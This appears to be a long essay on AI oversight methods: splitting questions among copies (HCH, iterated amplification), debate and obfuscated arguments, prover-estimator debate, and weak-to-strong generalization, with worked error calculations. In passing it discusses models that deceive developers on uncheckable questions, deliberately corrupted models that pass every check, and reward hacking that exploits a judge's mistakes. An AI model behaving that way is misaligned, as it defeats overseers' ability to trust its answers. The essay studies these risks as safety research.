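Evidence clearly helped, but the benefit of splitting is hard to see. The last two rows differ by only a claim or two, and Ought says the difference isn't significant. The researchers also chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the judgments. With other reasonable pass marks, the accuracy of the split version fell to 59 or 55 per cent, because judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely. More encouragingly, nine arguments for false claims had a step that roughly a quarter or more of its judges rated less than 25 per cent likely to hold, compared with only one argument for a true claim.

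Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, as anyone who read the full review would have known, because he mentions that one of them is a college graduate and gives other hints elsewhere. No short quotation could convey all these hints, so the second expert had no good way to object.

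The judges accepted another false claim because they didn't notice that its subclaims didn't fully support it. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that he discussed the politics and that he was excited about the film spreading. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and nothing connected his excitement to the politics. Catching this error would have required only a more careful judge or a smaller step, not more context. Ought thought larger trees might help with such errors, but had not yet tried them.

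### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI used splitting to train a model on a task that takes people many hours. A person normally has to read a novel to judge a summary of it, and Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated that this would make each training example over 50 times as expensive (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). They cut each book into short passages and had GPT‑3 summarize each one. Then they joined the summaries and had the model summarize those, until one summary was left. People trained the model at every level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two, and they only had to read the text the model had been given.

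This is construction without learned splitting, because a fixed rule did the splitting instead of the model. The researchers also didn't train a model to summarize a book in one step.

The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the models' summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

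Some of the mistakes came directly from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The researchers had expected such problems and gave the model summaries of earlier passages, which can't help when the explanation comes later.

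Compression can also remove details that matter later. Each level reduced the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. At one-seventh, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to about 14,000, then 2,000, then 300. A clue that looks unimportant in chapter three of a detective story disappears at the first level, and nobody at the higher levels can know that it existed. A person who is free to choose the questions could return to the text and ask who had been in the library. But Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds through dozens of details, each too minor for a chapter summary, and a person would already have to suspect that resentment to ask about it.

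GPT‑3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so many questions that used to need splitting no longer do. Splitting is still needed when the material is too large for one model to read and think through, such as a city's planning archive.

### Do offices show that problems don't split?

In 2022 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that ordinary working life already shows that building deliberation out of smaller judgments works badly. His post was deliberately one-sided, and he said his considered opinion was kinder, but the argument deserves an answer. He described HCH, the ideal tree of copies consulting copies, as an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies, he argued, work badly even though most of the people in them are trying to help, because explaining a job to someone else and fitting the results together takes a lot of effort.

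His best example is a contract. A business owner knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a better one than the two of them together. Businesses have had a strong financial reason to solve this problem for centuries, and they still haven't. He agrees that some work splits well, as production lines show, but argues that a general method of aligning AI has to split almost every hard problem it is used on, and that a single part that won't split can ruin the whole solution.

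Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that economists mostly explain waste in organizations by their members wanting different things, whereas copies of one person want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people broadly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. People often don't know how much their request will burden someone else. One commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus.

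The story shows, as Wentworth said, that good intentions aren't enough to coordinate people. It also shows that a good procedure can help a great deal, which supports the case for construction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that construction can use much better procedures than a company can. A company has to teach each new employee how to divide work and report results, while a developer who uses one model in every position only has to teach it once. Wentworth accepted this but thought that anyone who relied on it should make it central to the proposal and test it on people.

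Shah also predicted, before anyone played the relay, that it would go badly because ten minutes is too short to explain a hard problem to the next person. He would have been more optimistic about half an hour. His prediction makes the relay weaker evidence against construction, since someone fairly hopeful about the idea expected that result.

How much of this matters depends on what the developer wants. If Alice can't find a useful way to split a question, she can still answer it herself without help. A developer who wants somewhat better judgments about lectures can accept that quite often. Wentworth was arguing against people who hoped to use splitting as the main way to keep very capable AI systems under control, and for them a question that can't be split could be a disaster.

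### A four-year-old with unlimited copies

Even when a question splits well into smaller ones, someone has to be able to split it. Christiano imagines asking a four-year-old about political economy and letting the child consult as many copies of themselves as they like. He thinks the result would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. The child wouldn't know what to ask or what to do with the answers.

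The same child would also play terrible chess with unlimited copies, whereas Alice knew enough to check every move and so could identify every winning position. More steps seem to lead to better answers only above some threshold of competence.

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days to think are above the threshold. His main reason is that an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?", which a four-year-old would not. An adult who can't weigh conflicting studies can ask a copy to look for the best method, ask another what could be wrong with it, and use the answers. This one ability can therefore lead to many others. In computing, a machine with a few basic operations can run any program given enough memory and time. Adding operations makes it faster but doesn't let it compute anything new. If reasoning works like that, Alice with enough copies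 could eventually work out whatever an expert could.

But we don't know that reasoning has such a threshold. The child can't see what is missing, and perhaps we can't either. A much wiser person might think our tree of copies was a good process but that we weren't clever enough to use it. Christiano accepts that if there is no threshold, the child's failure is a strong reason to expect our own. He then makes the weaker claim that our considered judgment is at least likely to be much wiser than we are now. For many purposes that would be enough, since the alternative is to train on judgments that people make in seconds.

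The threshold also depends on time. Christiano says his own answers would be unreasonable if each copy had only a few seconds. So the relay's players may have been competent with an hour but not with ten minutes. A developer could test this by giving similar groups 10, 30 and 120 minutes per turn on the same kind of problem. Longer turns would make splitting easier, because each person could take in more of the context, but would also bring back the expense that construction was supposed to avoid.

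Some competence doesn't consist of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, distinguish what we know through step-by-step reasoning from what we learn by generalizing from many examples. They think experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident even when they couldn't write down an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. A radiologist who has looked at ten thousand scans may see at once that a shadow is harmless. If Alice, who hasn't seen those scans, splits the question into parts about the shadow's edge, shape and brightness, her copies can answer each part, but adding more copies doesn't give any of them the radiologist's experience.

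### A thousand steps without a mistake

Now suppose that the question does split and everyone is competent. A long chain of steps can still fail, because even careful people make mistakes. If an answer needs 1,000 steps to be right, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent.

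Repetition is a surprisingly cheap remedy. Have three people try each step separately and take the majority answer. If each is wrong with probability p, and if we count any two wrong answers as a wrong majority, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

At a 1 per cent error rate this comes to about 0.03 per cent, so the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right rises to about 74 per cent. With five tries per step it is about 99 per cent, whereas with only one try per step failure is almost certain.

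The calculation depends on the tries being independent. Suppose that one mistake in ten is shared, because a misleading question leads everyone to the same wrong answer. One person still has a 1 per cent chance of getting a step wrong, but with three tries per step, the chance of getting the whole thing right drops from 74 per cent to about 29. More tries cannot raise it above 37 per cent, because at each step there is a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone makes the same mistake. If every mistake is shared, the chance is 0.004 per cent with or without voting.

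Shared mistakes are normal in construction, since HCH consists of copies of one person and a developer would probably use copies of one model. Wei Dai and Shah both thought similar copies would work together more easily. But their similarity is a serious disadvantage for catching mistakes, as Shao's groups of identical agents showed. Alice can reduce the problem by having her helpers reach the same answer in different ways, such as adding up the budget by department and again by type of spending, or by including people like Bob, who make different mistakes.

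Language models can now complete very long chains of steps when their mistakes are mostly independent. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The model chose each move separately, seeing little more than the current position and the previous move, and the researchers repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead. Every move chosen this way was correct. But the researchers had given the model the rule for choosing a move, so the task was already split into steps, and each step had exactly one right answer. The result is good evidence that voting can control errors, but it is not evidence about how to split a claim like Romney's.

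In less tidy tasks, people check answers instead of voting on them, and checkers make mistakes too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A checker fixes 8 of them but also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 990 right answers. That adds about 10 new mistakes, for a total of about 12. Christiano is optimistic that careful people can remove errors faster than they introduce them, because they can examine their own reasoning in as much detail as they like. He calls this an intuition and says it depends on how reliable the people are to begin with.

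Combining smaller judgments may compound their errors. Whole-book summaries got lower scores than the model's work on individual parts of the task, and Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Training the model on all levels worked no better than training it only on the lower ones. Raters also couldn't catch many of these errors because they compared each summary only with the text the model had been given. If a low-level summary wrongly mentioned marriage, for example, a higher-level summary that repeated it counted as accurate.

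Wentworth adds that if a helper far down the tree comes up with a wrong but very persuasive argument, the people above will tend to pass it on, while they drop less persuasive mistakes. In a tree with a billion people, the arguments that reach the top may have been selected for persuasiveness many times over, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. The 1 per cent in the calculation then no longer describes the mistakes that matter.

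### Flaws that nobody can locate

The clearest examples of such arguments come from experiments on debate, a method closely related to construction. Two debaters defend different answers to a question that the judge couldn't answer alone. They split their arguments into smaller claims, choose one they disagree about, and split that again, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge follows a single path through a tree of claims that may be far too large to build. This works if the honest debater can always point to the part of the opponent's argument that is wrong.

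Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters first won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant, and new rules dealt with that. By 2020 the researchers had found a tactic they couldn't counter, which they called an obfuscated argument. A debater could build a false argument in which every step looked sound and neither side knew where the mistake was.

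A debater who has to defend a wrong answer can look for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater has probably assumed several false things, but neither debater knows which.

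The researchers illustrate this with RSA‑2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. Any such product must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater picks a number X below the square root and argues that RSA‑2048 has no prime factor up to X, and none between X and the square root, so it must be prime. (These ranges are slightly more precise than in the original example.) The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If they could keep identifying the false claim as the ranges got smaller, they would end up factoring the number.

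A sensible judge might reject this particular argument because finding factors is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano saw no similar clue in the physics debates. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the wrong one 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees what they would see if the argument were sound, with one debater insisting that there is a mistake somewhere and every checked step being correct. Honest arguments were often long as well. In two examples, the researchers had expanded less than half the tree and already had around 30 claims in each. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim at the bottom of the tree, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

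Barnes and Christiano believe the problem may also limit iterated amplification, even though nobody in it is trying to win a debate. When Alice's helpers send her a conclusion that rests on 1,000 steps, she is in the same position as the judge in a debate. She can trust the conclusion if the argument is short enough for her to find a mistake, or if the conclusion would still hold if a few steps were wrong. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

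One response is to make the debaters write out everything in a form that people can check, so that the opponent doesn't have to guess where to look. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is often impossible. An AI system may reach an answer by a short computation, while the version that people can follow has too many steps for the system to write out. Debate explores only part of the tree to avoid having to write out all of it.

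### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) gave a better response in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They noticed that the honest side loses because it has to find the mistake, so they changed the rules to remove that requirement. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

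In the RSA‑2048 example, if the factor is equally likely to be on either side of X, the estimator can give each of the two claims a probability of about 50 per cent. The prover wanted both claims to be true, but to beat the estimator, the prover has to say which one deserves a higher probability, and doesn't know. So a flaw that neither side can locate now counts against the prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly.

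The 1,000-step chain is an example of an unstable argument. Suppose every step is correct, but the estimator gives each one a 99 per cent chance of being true. If we treat the steps as independent, the conclusion looks almost certain to be false. The honest prover loses, because winning would require showing that one of those probabilities is too low, and 99 per cent is a reasonable estimate for a true claim. The argument is rejected because the rules give no way to distinguish it from a false argument of the same shape. This is deliberate, because the researchers would rather lose some true answers than accept false ones. But the prover needs only one stable argument to win, even if there are many unstable ones for the same conclusion. A programmer whose code depends on a thousand delicate steps might instead offer many tests of what the code does, so that doubt about any single test makes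 little difference.

These guarantees also assume that the judge is right about the simple claims at the bottom. The main results cover questions where a correct "yes" and a correct "no" both have a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgments. The proof for the estimator fixes the prover's strategy first and then finds good probabilities against it, so in practice training has to get both models close to the strategies the theory describes. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed. The July 2026 revision defines stability by the overall probability of each subclaim instead of its probability given other subclaims.

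Whether stability is a reasonable demand depends on the question, as the Romney claim shows. Massachusetts spending rose by about 24 per cent in dollars, so a small mistake in either year's figure would not change the conclusion that it rose. After inflation, spending fell by about 0.3 per cent, but an error of half a percentage point in the measure of inflation could turn that fall into a rise, so Alice would be right not to base her verdict on it.

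## How each route relies on the other

Prover-estimator debate builds an answer piece by piece, but it relies on prediction because its estimator is a predictor. Iterated amplification also relies on prediction. Conversely, a predictor of slow judgments can only learn from deliberations that someone has carried out. The two routes differ in how much of the work a model does by prediction, and a developer can choose almost any mixture.

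### Predicting the tree or building a tree of predictions

Christiano described two ways to use a predictor P to approximate HCH, the ideal tree in which copies of Alice consult further copies. P can predict HCH's answer directly, or it can predict what Alice would say after consulting a helper whose answers P supplies in the same way. He calls the second method HCHᴾ and says it will generally make worse predictions but is easier to implement.

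Alice's way of playing chess shows why the predictions get worse. She asks her helper about the position after each of thirty moves, and one wrong "yes" is enough to mislead her. Suppose White can't in fact force a win, and P wrongly sees one in 2 per cent of such positions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the thirty answers misleads her is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45.

When P predicts Alice accurately, it repeats her mistake. When P predicts HCH directly, it can skip her thirty questions, rely on the ideal tree playing perfect chess, and judge the position by its resemblance to others. It would then be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Alice could reduce the problem by questioning any "yes" that surprised her, but the direct predictor doesn't have it.

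Its problem is a lack of training data.

| What the model predicts | One training example | Can a developer collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's verdict after five days alone | A question and her answer | Yes, at five days each |
| Alice's answer after a day with the current model as her helper | A question, her subquestions and her answer | Yes, at a day each, but every round needs new ones |
| The answer of the full HCH tree | A question and the tree's answer | Only for very small trees, or where the right answer is known |

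The top row is the kind of prediction that Evans and colleagues attempted, and the middle row is a round of iterated amplification. The first gradually becomes the second as Alice gets more help and less time. For the bottom row, a single example from a ten-level tree would take over a billion days of work, so P would have to extrapolate from tiny trees. HCHᴾ avoids this, but Christiano notes that it can't be more capable than P, and he suspects it would be less capable.

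### Errors that come back in the next round

Distillation is a prediction problem. As Ought points out, it is much the same as predicting slow judgments in the first round, when there is little amplification. Construction therefore depends on all the assumptions that prediction does, and they must hold again in every round.

An ordinary predictor's mistakes affect whoever uses its answers. In iterated amplification, a model's mistakes also affect the next model, because Alice uses the current one to produce the next set of training data. Suppose the current model gets 1 per cent of its answers wrong and Alice asks it five subquestions for each question. If any wrong subanswer spoils her own answer, she will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Training the next model adds another percentage point, so its error rate is about 6 per cent. One more round brings the error rate to about 27 per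 cent.

Alice may notice some of the wrong subanswers, though, or reach the right conclusion in spite of them. While error rates are small,

next error rate ≈ k × c × e + d

where e is the current model's error rate, k is the number of subquestions, c is the chance that a wrong subanswer spoils Alice's answer, and d is the error that training adds. If c is 0.1 and k is 5, the error rate settles at d/(1 − kc), which is 2 per cent. If kc is greater than 1, errors grow with each round until the model is useless. Asking more subquestions can therefore make things worse unless Alice also gets better at spotting bad answers.

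The formula is optimistic because it treats every question as equally hard and every mistake as independent. But it suggests two remedies. Alice can check her helpers' answers more carefully, which lowers c, or the developer can train on cleaner data, which lowers d. *Trust Functions* takes the second approach. It uses a weak teacher's internal activity to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust, and trains the student only on those. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, the students did about as well as students trained on correct answers. When each student became the next teacher, results improved from round to round. However, all three subjects have right answers, which made it possible to find out which labels deserved trust.

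### Ninety-nine predictions for every deliberation

Christiano once described a scheme that mixes the two routes in a fixed proportion. It uses a very good predictor, which reads a log of past questions and answers and predicts the next entry. To answer a new question, the system adds it to the log and returns the predicted next entry. In 1 per cent of cases, it first gives Alice a training question, which she works on for a few days while consulting the predictor, and adds that question and her answer to the log. If the predictor is perfect, it gives the answers that Alice would give after consulting it, which are her considered judgment in Christiano's sense.

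The more queries Alice makes to the oracle, the lower the percentage has to be. Her queries follow the same rule, so each has a 1 per cent chance of setting off another training question. If she makes 50 queries per question, each training question leads to half of another on average, and the expected total is two. At 100 queries the expected total is infinite, so the developer would need a lower percentage.

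In the simplest version, the system picks its training questions at random from all possible questions, and this fails badly. Christiano's questions are computer files of up to a gigabyte, and nearly every such file is gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999 per cent of them and wrong about every question that anyone would want to ask. Random selection could also affect Alice's answers. If someone told her that 100,000 coin tosses had happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, she might well suspect a trick, and nobody could test in advance how she would respond.

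The fix is to train the predictor on the kind of question that comes up in practice. For example, while Alice works on Romney's claim, she asks what Massachusetts spent in 2004. The system sometimes records a subquestion like this in the log after a 1, which signals that the predictor must predict the next question. A 0 signals that it will be given a question and must predict the answer. The system can then generate a training question by sampling from the predictor's predictions of what follows a 1. As the predictor learns what Alice tends to ask, the training questions come to resemble her subquestions, and then the subquestions those lead to.

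So the scheme finds suitable training questions by itself, whereas the researchers had to find them by hand for the puzzles. It doesn't help much with rare questions. A kind of question that comes up once in 10,000 questions has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at all among 1,000 training questions. If the rare question is whether a new reactor is safe to open, Alice should answer it herself.

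### Reasoning that nobody sees

Prediction depends on construction first for its labels. Even one person's five-day deliberation is construction on a small scale if that person, like Jacobson with the Romney claim, combines what several others know. If a developer wants to predict what Alice would conclude after a year with a team of experts, the labels will have to come from an organized division of labour, probably including AI assistants. Any flaws in that process, such as a missing subquestion, become part of what the model learns to predict.

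A good predictor may also have to do much of the deliberation internally. Predicting what Alice will say after a minute might take only pattern recognition. But suppose she would spend two weeks on a mathematical question, breaking it into parts. A model that reliably predicts her answer will probably have to break the question into parts too, and decide which are worth working on. It would then be planning at least as well as she does on that question, possibly by steps she would not recognise.

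Rough models can predict a great deal. Forecasters predict the weather without following every cloud, and much of what people do is predictable without a model of their whole brain. A neural network may also learn to plan without anyone understanding how. So someone could plausibly build a predictor of human deliberation, but it wouldn't necessarily be safe to use. Suppose a model is very good at working towards a goal but less good at inferring which goal Alice has. On familiar questions it infers the right one and predicts her plans well. On an unfamiliar question it may get her goal wrong and produce a competent plan for something she doesn't want. This danger is greatest for predictors that are good but imperfect, because a perfect one would infer the right goal and a poor one couldn't produce a competent plan.

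Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can read it. But if training scores only the final prediction, it doesn't ensure that the written steps resemble Alice's reasoning, or even that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

A distilled model's reasoning is hidden too, but construction lets Alice examine it one layer at a time. She can ask the model the subquestions, combine the answers herself and see whether the result matches the model's direct answer. If it doesn't, she can check whichever subanswer looks wrong in the same way. A predictor trained only on final verdicts may be unable to answer the subquestions.

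### Strengthening the overseer or trusting the student

Researchers have compared the two routes under other names. *Scalable oversight* strengthens the overseer by giving people AI assistants or splitting up the task, so construction is one form of it. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is closer to prediction because it doesn't strengthen the overseer.

Jan Leike, who took part in OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, and that he expects to use both. People could judge answers with an AI assistant's help, and a strong model could then learn to generalize from their judgments. Or a developer could split tasks into the smallest possible parts and have a weak-to-strong model grade those. A developer could also use oversight wherever people can judge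 the result, and generalization where checking an answer is no easier than producing it or where data are scarce. Each approach can also test models trained with the other. A weak-to-strong model can grade a model trained through oversight, and people with AI assistants can look for problems in the behavior of a model trained through generalization.

Leike's main worry about generalization is that it requires a "leap of faith" on the questions that nobody can check. A very capable model would probably recognise those questions, so if it meant to deceive its developers, it would do so when answering them. He prefers to use generalization for validation, or to reduce the number of human labels needed.

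Leike also suggests checking whether a model's claims fit together. Its answer to a whole question should match the answer that its subanswers support, and it should give the same answer when someone asks the question differently. A model that passes enough of these checks is either telling the truth or what he calls an "incredibly consistent liar", and at some point lying that consistently takes more ability than the model has. This is a good argument that the model isn't lying, but a weaker one that it isn't mistaken. If Alice never thinks to ask about inflation, the prediction of her verdict and the verdict built from her subquestions may agree and both be wrong.

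Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that researchers should treat the two approaches as one field. One of their proposals combines them. A person H splits a task and gives the parts to a model W, forming a system called Amp(H, W). A stronger model then learns to imitate the system's answers, with some noise added to the labels. The noise is meant to stop the stronger model from learning to simulate Amp(H, W), mistakes included. It can hide small irregularities in the labels, but not a mistake that H and W make every time.

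They would test every method the same way, by hiding the correct answers in some subject from everyone except the testers and seeing how close each method gets to them. This assumes the model isn't trying to undermine the test. If it might be, a red team should deliberately corrupt copies of the model, and the method has to work on those copies too. One reply to their post predicts that no weak-to-strong method will pass this second kind of test but that some oversight methods will. A corrupted model can behave perfectly on every question people can check, and a method that relies purely on generalization has no other evidence to use.

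Radhakrishnan and colleagues also doubt that the checkable questions have to be easy. They suggest training on hard subjects where people can judge the results well, such as cryptography, and hoping that this carries over to AI safety. They find that easier to imagine than a jump from cryptography to population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how good it is for more or fewer people to exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that better deliberation alone, with well-trained judges and structured reviews, will be enough for tasks without clear answers. It suggests methods that split such tasks into parts people can check, then use those judgments to assess the whole.

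For tasks without an answer key, Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests a test that works for both routes. A tester deliberately adds a flaw to an answer. Nobody knows how good the original was, but the altered version is almost certainly worse, so a good predictor should score it lower and a good critic should find the flaw. The flaws must look natural, which Leike says is difficult to achieve. He also reports that a model trained to point out bugs helped people recognise faulty programs a little better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

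### Experiments that combine the two

Using construction to improve labels may not improve every model that learns from them. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), Sang, Wang and colleagues combined the answers of 17 small GPT‑2 models to science exam questions, which raised the accuracy of the labels from 66.1 to 68.9 per cent. The accuracy of the smallest student model rose from 65.9 to 67.8 per cent and that of the next from 67.6 to 68.8, but the largest stayed at 68.2. Sang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap between teacher and student was too wide for better labels to help.

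Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the strong model to improve the labels. Two copies of this 14-billion-parameter model argued for and against a proposed answer in three short speeches. A model half that size read the question and the debate, and learned from correct answers to judge which side was right. Lang and colleagues trained four such judges on different debates and averaged their verdicts on new questions. The strong model then learned from those averages. The last column shows the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the strong model recovered, first with plain weak labels and then with labels from the debates.

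| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student, plain labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% → 76.5% |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% → 69.2% |
| Everyday reasoning about a text | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% → 56.5% |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% → 70.0% |

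Debate recovered large shares of the gaps, but the gaps were small, so it added only 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy. The last row is the most relevant to predicting human verdicts but the least informative. Even the ceiling model scored only 50.8 per cent there, barely above chance, so recovering 70 per cent of the gap means very little.

Most of the benefit came from averaging several judges. With one judge and one debate, the share recovered was 0 to 9 points higher than with plain labels. Four judges that read the same debate did only slightly better than one, so the variety of the debates mattered. Lang and colleagues didn't report results for four judges trained without debates, which would have shown how much averaging helps on its own. Debates longer than three speeches didn't help.

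*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines amplification and distillation in a single loop. A strong model answers a question, and a weak model criticises the answer without having to give the right one or say which of two is better. The strong model answers better when it can see the criticism, and training then teaches it to answer that well without it. This is an unusual form of iterated amplification because the helper is weaker than the model it helps.

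Two experiments from 2026 tested when a critic improves a weak judge's labels. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy of it agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They compared this with letting the first model argue for its solution unopposed. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

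The researchers later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and found gains in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, ranging from 2.5 to 10.9 points in plain accuracy. In at least one case, the comparison overstates the benefit of debate. One judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with a debate and 0.682 with an unopposed argument, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Judges also tended to follow the critic. One of them recognised when the critic was right in 88 per cent of cases and when it was wrong in 47 per cent. In construction, a helper's mistakes therefore reach the final label quite easily, so c in the formula above may not be small.

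In these tests, a single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further replies added nothing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a case in which replies helped. The judge's verdicts were the training reward, so training could reward the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then stayed most reliable when it saw a solution, a critique and a reply, less so without the reply, and least so with the solution alone. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With a normal judge, the reply made no difference.

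So construction can improve the labels for a predictor, but the gain ranges from nothing to about ten points and depends heavily on the critic and the judge. These results come from questions with right answers, except for the row that was barely above chance. None of the experiments used human judgments that took hours to reach.

### What 10,000 verdicts would cost

A hypothetical budget shows why a developer would still want to mix the two. Suppose the developer needs considered verdicts on 10,000 questions, each of which takes one person five hours. In one plan, people give a slow judgment on 3 per cent of the questions and a 30-second judgment on all of them, and a model predicts the rest. Another plan adds an audit of 1 per cent of the questions. In each audit, people split the question into parts, answer them, and compare the result with the model's prediction. Assume each audit consists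 of twenty half-hour jobs, or ten hours of work.

| Plan | Work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| A slow judgment on every question | 10,000 × 5 hours | 50,000 |
| Prediction | 300 × 5 hours + 10,000 × 30 seconds | About 1,583 |
| Prediction with audits | The same + 100 × 10 hours | About 2,583 |

Prediction takes about 3 per cent as much time as doing everything slowly, or about 5 per cent with audits. The audit time is a guess, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. At 50 hours per audit, the third plan would take about 6,583 hours, still only 13 per cent of the time the first would take.

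The cheap plan produces less accurate verdicts. Evans and colleagues also left 3 per cent of the slow labels visible in their hardest test, and the best program's typical error on Fermi questions was about 34 percentage points. A current model should do better, but the developer would need the audits to know by how much. If audits overturn 10 of 100 predictions, the error rate for all the questions is probably between 5 and 18 per cent. If they overturn none, it is probably below 3 per cent, which could still mean almost 300 wrong verdicts.

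A hundred random audits would give nearly the same precision for a million questions as for 10,000, so the share of questions that need auditing falls as the job grows. But random audits provide little information about rare questions. If one question in a thousand is of a particular kind, a hundred audits have a 90 per cent chance of including none of that kind. A developer who has reason to worry about those questions has to pick some out and audit them separately.

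## Whether a value question has one considered verdict

An audit can show that a prediction is wrong only if the question has a verdict to compare it with. The Romney claim depended on a choice of measure, but the state's budget figures limited Alice to a few reasonable conclusions. A question of value may have no such figures to limit the answer. Both methods still need a verdict, prediction as its target and construction as the conclusion its subanswers lead to.

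### One kidney and two patients

A hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. One is 35, has been on the waiting list for a year, and would probably gain more years of life from the kidney. The other is 60 and has been on the list for four years. They are equally ill, and the kidney would suit both equally well. Who should get it?

Alice may have an answer within 20 seconds. In five days she could learn how long transplanted kidneys last, what years of dialysis are like and why hospitals use waiting lists. These facts might change her mind, but she would still have to judge for herself how many extra years of life for one patient outweigh three extra years of waiting by the other.

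A considered verdict is what a named person concludes after a specified deliberation, and "five days" leaves many details open. Alice might meet the younger patient first or the older one, and talk to a surgeon before or after a philosopher. Suppose she could repeat the five days many times, starting afresh each time, with such details varying. Let p be the share of runs in which she chooses the younger patient. If p is close to 0 or 1, she effectively has one considered verdict. If p is 0.6, she has two, and a single run shows only one of them. In some runs, she may never decide.

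Philosophers have long tried to define right answers by describing an ideal version of those five days, and people who work on AI have borrowed from them.

### Fitting principles to judgments

The political philosopher John Rawls called his version reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from what Rawls called considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. (These are the input to reflection, whereas a considered verdict is its output.)

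Suppose Alice judges that the younger of two patients should get a kidney. She looks for a principle that would explain her judgment, such as giving each kidney to whoever will gain the most years of life. Then she tries the principle on another pair, a 30-year-old who joined the list yesterday and a 35-year-old who has waited ten years. It favours the 30-year-old, which strikes her as unfair. She can amend the principle so that waiting time counts too, or keep it and give up her judgment that the result is unfair. She goes on like this until her principles and judgments agree.

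In the "wide" version that Rawls preferred, Alice also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant findings from psychology or economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this, so real reflection only approximates the ideal.

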